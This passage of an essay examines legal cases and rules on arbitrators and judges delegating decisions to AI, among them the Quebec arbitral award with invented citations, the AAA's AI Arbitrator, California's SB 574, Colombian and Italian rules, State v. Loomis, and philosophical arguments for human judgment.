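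The duty to keep deliberations secret comes closest to step 2. Once arbitrators start deliberating, they may not discuss the case with outsiders. The Court of Appeal has explained that this rule exists so that the award "reflects the opinion of the arbitrators alone". Sheehan's remaining reason was public confidence in arbitration, which depends on what the public believes about machines and could change.

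An arbitrator may still use research assistants, clerks or translators, or consult colleagues. Gowling WLG, another law firm, reads the judgment as drawing the line where someone or something else "takes over the reasoning and writing process". Santé Québec had cited cases in which immigration officers used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook and the Federal Court upheld their decisions. Sheehan answered that the evidence in those cases showed that the officer, not the software, had made the decision.

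His general remarks about AI are weaker. He wrote that computer programs follow a logic "designed to produce a predetermined result" and so cannot exercise discretion. That describes older rule-based software better than language models, which don't follow a programmed rule for each case. An arbitrator's duty to the parties is a stronger defence of the annulment than claims about what AI cannot do.

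### What invented citations prove

The fake citations were the only authorities supporting Jeanniot's own reasoning. Sheehan, the judge, concluded from this that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome".

Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review, according to Mayer Brown. He said he had assessed the case and drafted the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and did not check what it gave him.

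The citations don't show which account is true. An award full of imaginary cases could come from an arbitrator who asked a system to decide the case and signed the result, or from one who decided the case alone and then asked for footnotes. The invented citations prove that nobody checked them, and the fact that all of them were invented suggests that the tool supplied all the legal support, but neither fact proves that Jeanniot failed to decide the case himself.

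Two details in the judgment do count against his version. He said that he wanted "additional" authorities, but the only other case references in the award appear where he summarised the parties' arguments. The invented material also went beyond footnotes to several paragraphs describing what the imaginary courts had held, so either the tool wrote those paragraphs or Jeanniot described decisions he had never read. The tool probably supplied a good part of the legal argument. He could still have concluded for himself, after hearing both sides, that a notice filed about two and a half years after the deadline was too late.

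The best defence of the court's inference is that an arbitrator who must give reasons has to judge more than the outcome. Jeanniot had to decide whether the 90-day limit was valid, which is a legal question, and if the tool supplied the law on it, the tool did much of the work the parties had given him. Osman and ARIHQ had alleged only that he delegated part of his power to decide, and the evidence supports that narrower claim well. It does not show that he left the whole decision to a machine. The judgment mentions no evidence from Jeanniot about how he had worked, whereas the officer in *Pintarich* gave evidence about what he had and had not considered.

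The court could intervene only because it treated Jeanniot's failure to check as a failure to decide, which made it delegation. If he had read a real case and badly misunderstood it, he would have made an error of law, and the award would have stood.

### A flawless award that nobody judged

Suppose instead that an AI system had written the entire award, that every citation was genuine, and that Jeanniot had signed it unread. The judgment could be used to argue for or against such an award. On Sheehan's account of why the mandate is personal, the parties would have received only a signature from their arbitrator. But he also held that a court should weigh the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the proceedings, and the effect on the award. In the actual case, he found a probable effect because a party could reasonably think that a proper check would have made Jeanniot reconsider.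 That would be hard to argue if the award were flawless.

The post *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, on legal publisher Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, concludes that using AI in drafting would not by itself have justified annulment if the arbitrator had verified the authorities. That seems right if the arbitrator tests the draft against the evidence and comes to agree with it, but it is much less convincing if the arbitrator checks only the footnotes or signs without reading. In those cases the arbitrator has no opinion for the award to reflect, so it makes little sense to ask whether a more careful check would have changed it. A court that upheld the award because the answer was correct would be treating the ban on delegation as a way to prevent mistakes. Given Sheehan's reasons, I expect a court would annul an award signed unread, but he left himself room to decide otherwise.

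Courts may seldom face the question because deliberations are secret. The parties in Quebec had strong evidence of AI use only because the tool had made mistakes anyone could look up. As legal AI tools improve, they will make fewer such mistakes, and an arbitrator who signs whatever the system produces will be harder to catch.

Sheehan's remedy fits the weaker version of step 2, under which a decision that nobody judged is defective but stands until someone challenges it. Parties in Quebec have three months from receiving an award to ask a court to annul it, and Osman and ARIHQ filed just under three months after Jeanniot issued the award. If they had missed the deadline, they could not have asked for annulment, no matter how little he had judged. In *Pintarich*, the majority found that there had never been a decision about the interest, so the tax office did not need a court to annul one.

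### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American court could have answered the same question a few months earlier but did not. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, had brought an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, claiming that it had broken competition law and made him overpay. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) administered the case, and the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, ruled for Valve in January 2025.

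*Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025), filed by LaPaglia's lawyer that April, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. It alleged that Saydah had wrongly combined LaPaglia's claim with those of 22 other people, had refused to hear important evidence, and had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The contract provided for "a neutral arbitrator" who would give a written decision with reasons, and the petition argued that the parties had expected the arbitrator to be human.

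The evidence of outsourcing was circumstantial. The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. Saydah issued a roughly 30-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year, and was due to leave for the Galápagos. He had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. The award contained statements that nobody had made in evidence, including one that the children's game Roblox was having success with horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person had written that paragraph, and the reply was that the style suggested AI.

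This evidence is weaker than the evidence in Quebec. A hurried arbitrator could have added half-remembered facts about the games industry without AI, and a chatbot's assessment of who wrote a paragraph proves very little. Valve replied that the lawyer who had represented LaPaglia in the arbitration had recently been punished for filing a brief with AI-fabricated citations. It also complained that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that did not contain it. *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, traced the quotation to an annotation in an old volume of reports.

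In December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition because the sum in dispute did not exceed the court's $75,000 threshold for jurisdiction. She did not say whether Saydah had used AI or whether doing so would have mattered.

An American court might well have upheld even the award in the Quebec case. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets courts set aside an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, doubts an invented citation alone "would be enough" to set one aside. LaPaglia's lawyer therefore needed to show that Saydah had let AI decide the case, which is much harder to prove than a false citation.

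### The AAA's AI arbitrator

Osman and LaPaglia both complained of something they had not agreed to. Since late 2025 the AAA has offered a service called AI Arbitrator to parties who do agree. It works as follows:

1. The parties to a low-value construction dispute choose to use the system. The case must be one that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, without live witnesses.
2. The system assesses the evidence and the merits of each side's case, and drafts a recommended award with legal reasoning.
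3. A human arbitrator reviews the draft for accuracy, edits it, and signs it as the final and binding award.

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past decisions to predict how a human arbitrator would have ruled, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI in legal work, *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). Accuracy therefore means agreement with what a human would have decided, as it did in the story prize.

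Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the human arbitrator then decides the case or defers to the draft. The AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgment and to verify what AI tools produce. An arbitrator who reads the documents first and then tests the draft against them has judged the case, but one who looks for errors in a well-written draft may have judged only the draft and will tend to miss whatever it leaves out.

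The public evidence of results so far is mostly about speed and demand. The AAA expects a case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, and its chief executive, Bridget McCormack, has said that requests to use the tool have flooded in. These statements don't show how many awards the service has produced, how long reviewers spend on each, or how often they change the result. If reviewers rarely change the result, the drafts could be good or the reviewers could be deferring to them. The AAA could learn more by having some reviewers decide the case before they see the draft.

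### Whether consent waives the judgment or creates another role

Parties who use this service have agreed to let a machine write the first draft of their award, but not to give up the human judgment that the AAA promises them. If the reviewer signed without reading, the parties would have much the same complaint as Osman, even though they had consented to the machine drafting.

It would be different if two companies agreed to be bound by a program's output with no human review. This would not be a typical waiver of their right to an arbitrator's judgment, because a waiver normally gives up a protection within a role that otherwise stays the same. For example, a party who learns that the arbitrator never read the file, but decides not to object because the result is acceptable, has waived the complaint. Similarly, under English law, a party who continues with an arbitration without objecting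 to an irregularity may lose the right to object later.

The two companies, by contrast, never had an arbitrator whose judgment they could waive. Their agreement is more like a lease that ties the rent to a published price index. The index determines what the tenant owes, and both sides are bound by it, without any judgment about the tenant's circumstances. I think this is the better description of fully automated arbitration, and it leaves the constitutive claim intact, because the parties have replaced the arbitrator's job with a different one rather than had a program do it.

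Consent therefore limits the argument. Most of Sheehan's case for a personal mandate came from respect for the parties' choices, which is a reason to use the machine when they chose it. A defender who still objects has to rely on step 5 and show that human judgment is worth keeping even for people who would rather not pay for it, which is hard to show when two building firms are arguing over an invoice.

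The choice of words matters in practice because courts give arbitral awards special treatment. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the federal act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. That seems to favour parties who chose a machine, but she thought enforcement was questionable if no human signs off on the award. French law is clearer, and allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. Two French companies might still be able to make a binding contract to accept a program's answer, but the winner would probably have to sue on the contract instead of enforcing an award.

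Consent also has to be genuine, and many people bound by arbitration clauses had little say in them. LaPaglia was bound by Steam's subscriber agreement, and Osman by terms that ARIHQ had negotiated with the ministry for all its members. The AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, where one side typically writes the contract. If a company's standard terms sent every complaint to a program, customers could fairly object that the company had chosen the new role and they had only clicked to accept it, though they could not say that an arbitrator had failed to judge their case.

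### California's ban on delegation

California now has a law on the matter. The state Senate passed SB 574, a bill by Senator Thomas Umberg, in January 2026. The AAA opposed it, and the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, warned that the text at the time would make AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable". Both houses approved the final version on 31 August with no votes against, and the governor signed it on 30 September. Like most California laws, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

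The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids an arbitrator to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. It also forbids arbitrators to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they first tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment. Under that rule, an arbitrator who did what Jeanniot says he did would have had to disclose the added authorities, and the parties' lawyers would probably have found within minutes that the cases did not exist.

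The law makes no exception for parties who consent. Its effect on the AAA's service depends on whether a recommended award counts as part of the arbitrator's decision-making. A system that weighs the evidence and proposes a winner seems to do part of that. The AAA can reply that the human arbitrator makes every decision and uses the draft as help. The June version barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Legislators dropped that clause, which gives the AAA's reply some support. But the Assembly committee had regarded that clause and the others listed with it as mostly different ways of saying "delegate", so removing it may not have changed much. The section sets no penalty and leaves open whether a court should annul an award when an arbitrator breaks the rule.

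Umberg justified the bill mainly by saying that AI is "far from perfect". This capability claim will weaken as the tools improve, but his ban would apply equally to a perfect system. The constitutive claim would justify such a ban for arbitrators whose parties expect them to judge. It does not explain why parties who knowingly want something else should be denied it.

Federal law may let those parties avoid a state ban. Horton told Bloomberg Government in February that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration risked conflicting with the Federal Arbitration Act, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with what it regards as arbitration's fundamental attributes. A company relying on that argument would have to persuade a court that a process without a human arbitrator is still arbitration. If the company instead argued that the program was not an arbitrator, California's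 ban might not apply, but the company could lose the ability to enforce the result under the federal act.

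## Judges who rely on AI for a ruling

A judge's duty to decide in person has to come from the law that sets up the court. It cannot come from the parties' agreement, as an arbitrator's does, because the parties to a lawsuit do not choose their judge. A federal court in Nevada has held that a ruling counts as a judge's act for one purpose even if the judge gave it no thought, while Colombia's Constitutional Court made a ruling's validity depend on when the judge had reached his decision.

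### *Phillips v. Parlade*

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, represented himself in a Nevada family court case and filed five motions. Judge Mari Parlade denied them as frivolous in a single document because they lacked a heading that the local rules require, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips replied that his motions did have the heading, but not in capital letters. Yona writes in *No Can Sue* that Phillips took this as proof that Parlade had left the documents entirely to AI without looking at the result.

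That is a poor inference. A language model would be unlikely to miss a heading because of its capitals. A crude text search or a person in a hurry might miss it, and a strict judge could have seen the heading and insisted on the capitals anyway.

Phillips sued Parlade in federal court. American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. Phillips argued that this immunity did not apply because a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" is not a judicial act. This is the strong version of step 2. He also relied on an exception for judges who act in "clear absence of all jurisdiction".

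On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit and barred Phillips from filing it again. To decide whether an act is judicial, she considered four factors, which the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the region, attributes to its 2001 decision in *Duvall v. County of Kitsap*:

1. whether the act is a normal judicial function;
2. whether the events occurred in the judge's chambers;
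3. whether the controversy centred on a case then before the judge;
4. whether the events arose out of a confrontation with the judge in an official capacity.

Navarro found that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute centred on Phillips's own case. Phillips had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers and had cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

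All four factors describe the judge's outward act and leave out the judge's thinking, for good reason. Immunity exists so that people who lose a case will appeal instead of suing the judge. If it depended on how much thought the judge had given the case, any losing party could allege that there had been none, and judges would have to testify about their deliberations. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court extended immunity to an Indiana judge who had given a case very little consideration. He had approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without holding a hearing or notifying the girl. If immunity covers that order, it would be odd to deny it for another order because a program wrote it.

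*Phillips* therefore settles only whether a litigant can sue the judge. As the law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out in *Reason*, a litigant can still raise the same objection on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. Consistent with Navarro's decision, an appeal court could set aside a ruling because the judge never considered the motions. The ruling would be a judge's act, but a defective one, which fits the weaker version of step 2 rather than the strong version applied in *Pintarich*.

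No court has found that Parlade used AI. Navarro held that the suit would fail even if the allegation were true, and Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, observes that no fact in her decision supports the allegation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge counted at least ten federal cases that Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful.

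Judges who rely on AI complicate the claim that someone must be accountable for the result. Judges do answer for their rulings, since they usually have to give reasons and may face an appeal or a disciplinary body. But they don't pay damages to the people they wrong, even when they do so deliberately. So the fact that a person, unlike a program, can be sued is not a good reason to keep human judges.

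### The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court was reviewing the ruling itself, so it could examine how the judge had reached it. Its *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* concerned a five-year-old boy with autism whose mother had asked his health insurer to stop charging fees for his therapy and to pay for his transport. A municipal judge ruled largely in her favour in December 2022, and a circuit judge upheld that ruling on 30 January 2023.

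The circuit judge set out the relevant constitutional provisions, described a 2016 case with very similar facts, and concluded that the fees were a barrier to the boy's care. He then said he would use AI to "extend the arguments" for the decision he had made. He asked the free version of ChatGPT four questions, including whether courts should grant claims like this one, and copied the questions and answers into his judgment.

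The judge testified to the Constitutional Court that he had made the decision himself and had used ChatGPT much as he might look up a document in a library. The court accepted this and found that he had finished his own analysis before adding the AI's text, so ChatGPT had not replaced him and his ruling was valid.

The court explained that the opposite order would have been wrong because AI may not replace a judge's reasoning in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, giving reasons or reaching the decision. Replacing it would violate the guarantee of the "natural judge", a person's right to be heard by the court that the law has assigned to the case. This reason passes the equal-accuracy test, because a program that always reached the right answer would still not be the assigned judge.

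The evidence that the Colombian judge decided before consulting ChatGPT was good but not conclusive. His written judgment shows only the order in which he presented his reasons, so he could have consulted ChatGPT first and written up the law afterwards. He also had an obvious interest in saying that he had decided first. But the first ruling and the 2016 case both pointed to the same result, so he hardly needed ChatGPT to find it. The arbitrator in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* gave a similar account and lost, but the only authorities behind his reasoning were imaginary, whereas the Colombian judge relied on real ones and had disclosed his questions.

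Deciding before consulting AI is useful evidence that a judge has judged the case, but judging doesn't require it. Judges make up their minds after reading briefs in which the lawyers argue for how to resolve the case. A judge who first reads an AI system's analysis, tests it against the evidence and rejects half of it has also judged the case. In Colombia, ChatGPT's answers did not harm the ruling, largely because they added nothing to it, and the court complained of "unnecessary and superfluous" argument.

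One of the answers also attributed the fee exemption to a 2015 law that does not deal with it. The court found that the judge had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility. It also limited what judges may ask a general-purpose tool. They may ask what autism is or where to look for case law, at their own risk, but asking how to resolve a case is "not admissible". That would rule out some of this judge's questions, even though he had already decided the case when he asked them.

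### Rules that reserve the decision to a judge

Legislators and judicial councils have begun to write the same limit into general rules. Most of these rules have a similar effect, but the reasons for them differ.

Italy has the most direct provision. Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, published as Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), provides that every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings is "always reserved to the magistrate". The article gives no reason. Two weeks later, the judiciary's governing council gave reasons in CSM's *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), citing fundamental rights and the independence and impartiality of the courts.

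Judicial independence is a reason not to delegate rulings to AI even if the AI is as accurate as a judge, because a court that relied on a private company's system would depend on that company. But this objection would be much weaker if the courts built and controlled the system themselves, so it supports banning outside influence more than requiring a person to decide.

In July 2026 the Italian council allowed courts to experiment with AI on case files, and distinguished between reconstructing a case and evaluating it. In practice the two overlap, because anyone who summarises a long file must choose which facts to include. A judge who reads only the summary has let someone or something else make part of the assessment that Article 15 reserves for judges.

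Recital 61 of the European Union's AI Act is often quoted for its statement that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law but are not binding by themselves. The Act's binding text classes systems that assist judges as high-risk, which subjects them to special requirements but does not ban them. The recital justifies this classification partly by the risk of bias, error and opacity, which is mostly a claim about what the systems can do, and partly by what is at stake for fair trials and the rule of law. It does not explain why a person must make the final decision. In its 2024 guidelines, the Canadian Judicial Council also tells judges not to delegate their decisions, and emphasizes judicial independence.

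India's draft rules come closer to the constitutive claim. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, published for comment in June 2026, would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". They would forbid any judicial outcome reached "solely on the basis of AI-generated information, data, or analysis", and no authority could relax that ban. These provisions do not mention how well the system performs, so they would apply even to a perfect one. The draft presents "human primacy" as a principle in its own right, alongside judicial independence. Under a separate accountability rule, a judge who relied on AI could not blame its hallucinations for a plainly wrong decision.

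Under the draft, courts would have to start from a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption and give written reasons for refusing a tool.

The word "solely" is the weak point, because a judge who glanced at one page of the file before signing an AI-written ruling could claim to have relied on something else as well. The draft partly closes this gap by requiring "independent judicial evaluation" of anything AI produces on how to decide a case. But it also lets the responsible officer skip checking an output for accuracy, as long as the officer records why. That is a surprising concession in a country where, according to Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*, a trial court had recently relied on precedents that AI made up.

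All of these rules reserve the decision to the judge, but they leave open whether a judge who signs a draft has made the decision in it.

### The law-clerk objection

Judges have long signed opinions that other people drafted. Most American federal judges employ law clerks, usually recent law graduates, who research the cases and often write the first draft. Lawyers know this and still treat the opinion as the judge's. Given this practice, it is not obvious why a judge may not sign a draft written by an AI program.

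The objection is even stronger when one side's lawyers drafted the order. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticised trial judges who copy the winning side's proposed findings word for word, but held that such findings are still the court's own. If a judge can adopt the words of an advocate paid to favour one side, adopting the words of a neutral program looks like a modest step.

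A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that writing an opinion is different from deciding a case. The judge decides by settling the outcome and adopting the reasons. To adopt reasons, a judge must read and understand them, believe that they justify the result, and be willing to change the result if they do not. In *Anderson*, the trial judge announced who had won, and briefly why, before asking the winner's lawyer to write the findings, and the losing side had a chance to respond. The Supreme Court relied on those facts to reject the suggestion that the judge had accepted the lawyer's work uncritically.

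This reply seems right, but it has two consequences that some defenders will dislike. First, judges may use AI drafts, because step 2 doesn't depend on who chose the words, provided the judge has settled the outcome and adopted the reasons. Second, some existing practice is wrong, because a judge who signs a clerk's opinion unread decides in name only, just like one who signs a program's. The objection therefore refutes the view that judges must write their own opinions, but not step 2.

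The Quebec court argued that writing out reasons exposes mistakes. That is a real benefit, but judges whose clerks draft their opinions have gone without much of it for generations, which weakens the court's argument. Few people would conclude that these judges were not deciding their cases.

A clerk differs from a program mostly in degree. A clerk has usually read the whole file, can explain why the draft leaves out an awkward precedent, and may warn the judge that the planned result looks wrong. Campo and Gaston (2026) classified the tasks of judges' assistants in Italy and listed critical assessment among those that cannot be automated. That claim depends on what programs are able to do, and they can already answer questions about their own drafts. Speed is a more lasting difference. A clerk may need days to write an opinion, which gives the judge time to read it before the next one arrives,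 while a program can produce a hundred drafts in a morning.

Recent mistakes show that adoption can fail with staff as well as with software. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and allegations nobody had made. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, the New Jersey judge, Julien Neals, had banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting, and blamed a law student for the errors in a document his court had issued. The errors show that the judges had put their names to reasons they had not properly checked but, as with Jeanniot, do not prove that anybody else chose the outcome.

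A judge's false citation also does more harm than a lawyer's. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, told the ABA Journal that "when judges do it, it becomes the law." A Georgia divorce ruling that relied on fake cases had legal effect until an appeal court overturned it.

### Courts with too many cases

The reply to the law-clerk objection works best for an appeal judge who issues a few opinions a month, but most people who go to court meet a much busier judge. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026), a study of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, opens by quoting US Chief Justice John Roberts, who expects AI to affect judicial work "particularly at the trial level". India had more than 56 million cases waiting in June 2026, according to the blog post *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026).

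Suppose a judge has sixty cases in a five-hour day, or five minutes each, and a program has drafted a ruling in every one. The judge listens to the parties for four minutes and reads the draft for one. That may be enough in an easy case, because an experienced judge can quickly see that a tenant has no defence, but it isn't enough in a hard one, and the judge may need more than a minute to discover that the case is hard. A program that flagged the difficult cases would help, but it would be deciding which people get a judge's attention.

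Some of this work needs no judge. Under the federal rules in the United States, if a defendant never responds to a claim for a fixed sum, the court's clerk can enter judgment for that sum. Step 1 does not apply because there is nothing left to judge, and a program could do the same job. The work on Phillips's motions could be divided similarly. Checking whether a document contains a required heading is clerical, but deciding whether to throw out five motions over a missing heading or let the litigant correct them takes judgment. If Parlade had left the checking to software and made that decision herself, Phillips would have had no complaint about delegation, although he might still have thought the result absurd.

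Judges who use AI properly in contested cases save less time than it might appear. The Colombian court worried that having to verify everything a tool produced might even give judges more work. Better tools will need less verification, but a judge must still read and think about even a flawless draft before adopting it. The people who run the courts determine what happens to any time saved. De Robbio (2026), in *L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice*, warns of a "dangerous pairing" between AI and pressure on Italian judges for output. If court managers respond to faster drafting by requiring each judge to close more cases, judges will have a persuasive draft in front of them and no more time to think than before.

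But someone still waiting for a ruling after ten years has not had a judge's decision either. For a small debt, many people would sensibly prefer a program's answer next week, with a right to a full hearing if they dislike it, though someone facing prison may choose differently. A legislature could set up such a procedure openly, and the argument would then be about step 5, whether a judge's attention is worth the delay. In Italy, Parliament would first have to amend Article 15. A judge there who signed sixty unread drafts a day would already be violating it, but the litigants could not easily find out.

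## Criminal sentencing and the claim to be judged by a person

Someone who would accept a program's answer about a small debt might still want a person to decide whether they go to prison. This is easy to understand while programs make mistakes, but harder to explain when the program and the judge would impose the same sentence. Several writers have tried to say what the defendant would then lose. The best-known case on the subject, *State v. Loomis*, involved a program that advised a judge rather than replacing him.

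### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting and said he had driven the car. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account.

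The judge, Scott Horne, received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place and treat offenders. COMPAS compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders. It then rates three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor told Horne they were relevant to the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He refused probation and imposed consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision. The maximum was seventeen and a half years.

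Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process. He could not check it because Northpointe kept its formula secret. He said he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, but the score described groups of offenders. He also objected that it took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and upheld the sentence, but it restricted how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

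Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, which is close to the difference between assistance and delegation. The court also justified the limits on the grounds that COMPAS predicts reoffending and identifies treatment needs, while a sentence is also supposed to deter other people and punish the offender. This reason would apply even to a perfect forecast, because knowing whether Loomis will commit another crime does not establish how many years he deserves for this one.

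Horne later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the justices found that he had given the score "little or no weight". Both claims are hard to reconcile with the sentencing hearing, where he listed the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. Like the Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT, he had an interest in saying that the program made no difference. But he had plenty of other reasons in Loomis's record, which included twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

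Another justice, Shirley Abrahamson, would have required judges to explain on the record how far a risk tool can be trusted. She complained that her court did not understand COMPAS and had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief about it. Her point bears on step 3, because a judge who cannot find out how a score was produced has few ways to test it and may just pass it on or ignore it.

Loomis had a human judge, Horne, who heard his account of the shooting and did not believe it. To see what a defendant might lose without one, suppose a later program had chosen six years, Horne would have chosen the same, and a clerk had read out the program's answer.

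### Bearing the moral weight of a correct decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that this defendant has suffered a wrong even though the sentence is correct. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone is owed recognition respect, the respect due to a person simply as a moral equal, whatever their merits. The philosopher Stephen Darwall drew attention to this kind of respect in 1977.
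2. Some decisions can change the course of a person's life, and some deciders, such as judges and doctors, already have duties to that person because of their role. In these cases, recognition respect requires somebody to take responsibility for the decision, aware of what it will mean for this person. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. A program cannot bear that weight. It has no self-consciousness and does not share the vulnerability of the person it is judging.
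4. An official who reports the program's answer without endorsing it does not bear the weight either.
5. So a defendant sentenced in this way has not received the respect they were owed.

Susienka's argument passes the equal-accuracy test and differs from the accountability claim, because she says explicitly that her concern would remain if the decision were right and there were nothing to hold anyone accountable for. She supplies the good that a defender of the constitutive claim needs at step 5 of the original argument, one that depends on the role holder's judging. In a criminal court, that good is the defendant's being seen by another person while that person decides what to do with them.

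The argument also counts against many human judges. Susienka writes that such a decision "ought not leave us cold", but a judge with sixty cases in a day may feel nothing about the fortieth. Susienka can consistently say that this judge also fails to show respect. Even so, a defendant has to compare the program with the available judge, who may offer very little recognition.

Susienka's argument also permits more use of AI than its conclusion suggests. It requires the judge to endorse the sentence, but not to have thought of it first, just as a judge can adopt a law clerk's draft. A judge who hears the defendant, thinks about what six years would do to him, and concludes that the program's proposal is right has borne the weight of the decision. Susienka doubts that this would happen often. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warned that people asked to supervise automated systems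 can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control. Her doubt is about how people behave under pressure, and it is reasonable, since doctors who sign off on automated insurance denials seem to overrule them rarely. But a court could reduce the problem, for instance by having judges choose a sentence before they see the program's.

Her complaint about statistics is less convincing. She writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case", and that a defendant deserves a judgment about their own case, not a report about similar people. But Horne was also generalising when he inferred from Loomis's failures on supervision that he would fail again. No judge can predict what someone will do without some idea of what similar people tend to do. A narrower objection does hold. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed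 person who was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence, even if they have never been violent. A judge who knows the person can notice this and discount the score. The department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about one case in ten. This is a good reason to have somebody look at each defendant, but only because it improves accuracy, and it would no longer apply if the program made the same correction.

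Susienka also thinks that handing over these decisions harms the people who hand them over. Judges who apply a harsh law to a particular person keep facing the question of whether the law is right. If a program imposed the sentences, legislators and voters might hear much less about what their laws do. This part of her argument concerns a benefit to the public, so it would apply even if every defendant were content with the program.

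### Judges who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue from the premise that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be open to having similar decisions made about them. They call this role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could face the same charge next year before a jury that includes the neighbour. The juror therefore judges with the thought "there but for the grace of God", and the verdict is something citizens do to one another as equals. A program can never be a defendant, so its verdict cannot be an act between equals. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges "when it incorporates robo-defendants". They do not rely on the usual defence of human judges, that people catch errors machines miss, because they think it "will wear thin as technology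 evolves".

The criminal jury is their main example, although they accept that role-reversibility is not the historical reason for it. The argument applies less easily to a professional judge. Horne could in principle stand trial for fleeing a traffic officer, but he probably did not expect to. If role-reversibility requires only that a judge could legally be tried, almost every judge meets it, including one who feels no kinship with defendants. If it requires judges to feel that they could have been the defendant, many do not meet it, and a poor defendant may notice that a prosperous judge lacks this feeling.

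Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system of AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. Human judges may need to be subject to the law they apply, but it doesn't follow that programs do. This argument is persuasive for some of the ends. One purpose of making rulers live under their own rules is to stop them from imposing burdens they escape, and a program has no comfortable life to protect. The argument is less persuasive for self-rule, because if part of a verdict's value is that fellow citizens reached it, a fair verdict from another source lacks that part of the value.

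A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy is impossible to automate "even in principle". A program could take two years off the sentence of a defendant who is dying or has small children. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably answer that this is only a reduction, and that mercy has to come from someone who could have insisted on the full sentence and was moved not to. The distinction is real, but the defendant serves the same amount of time either way.

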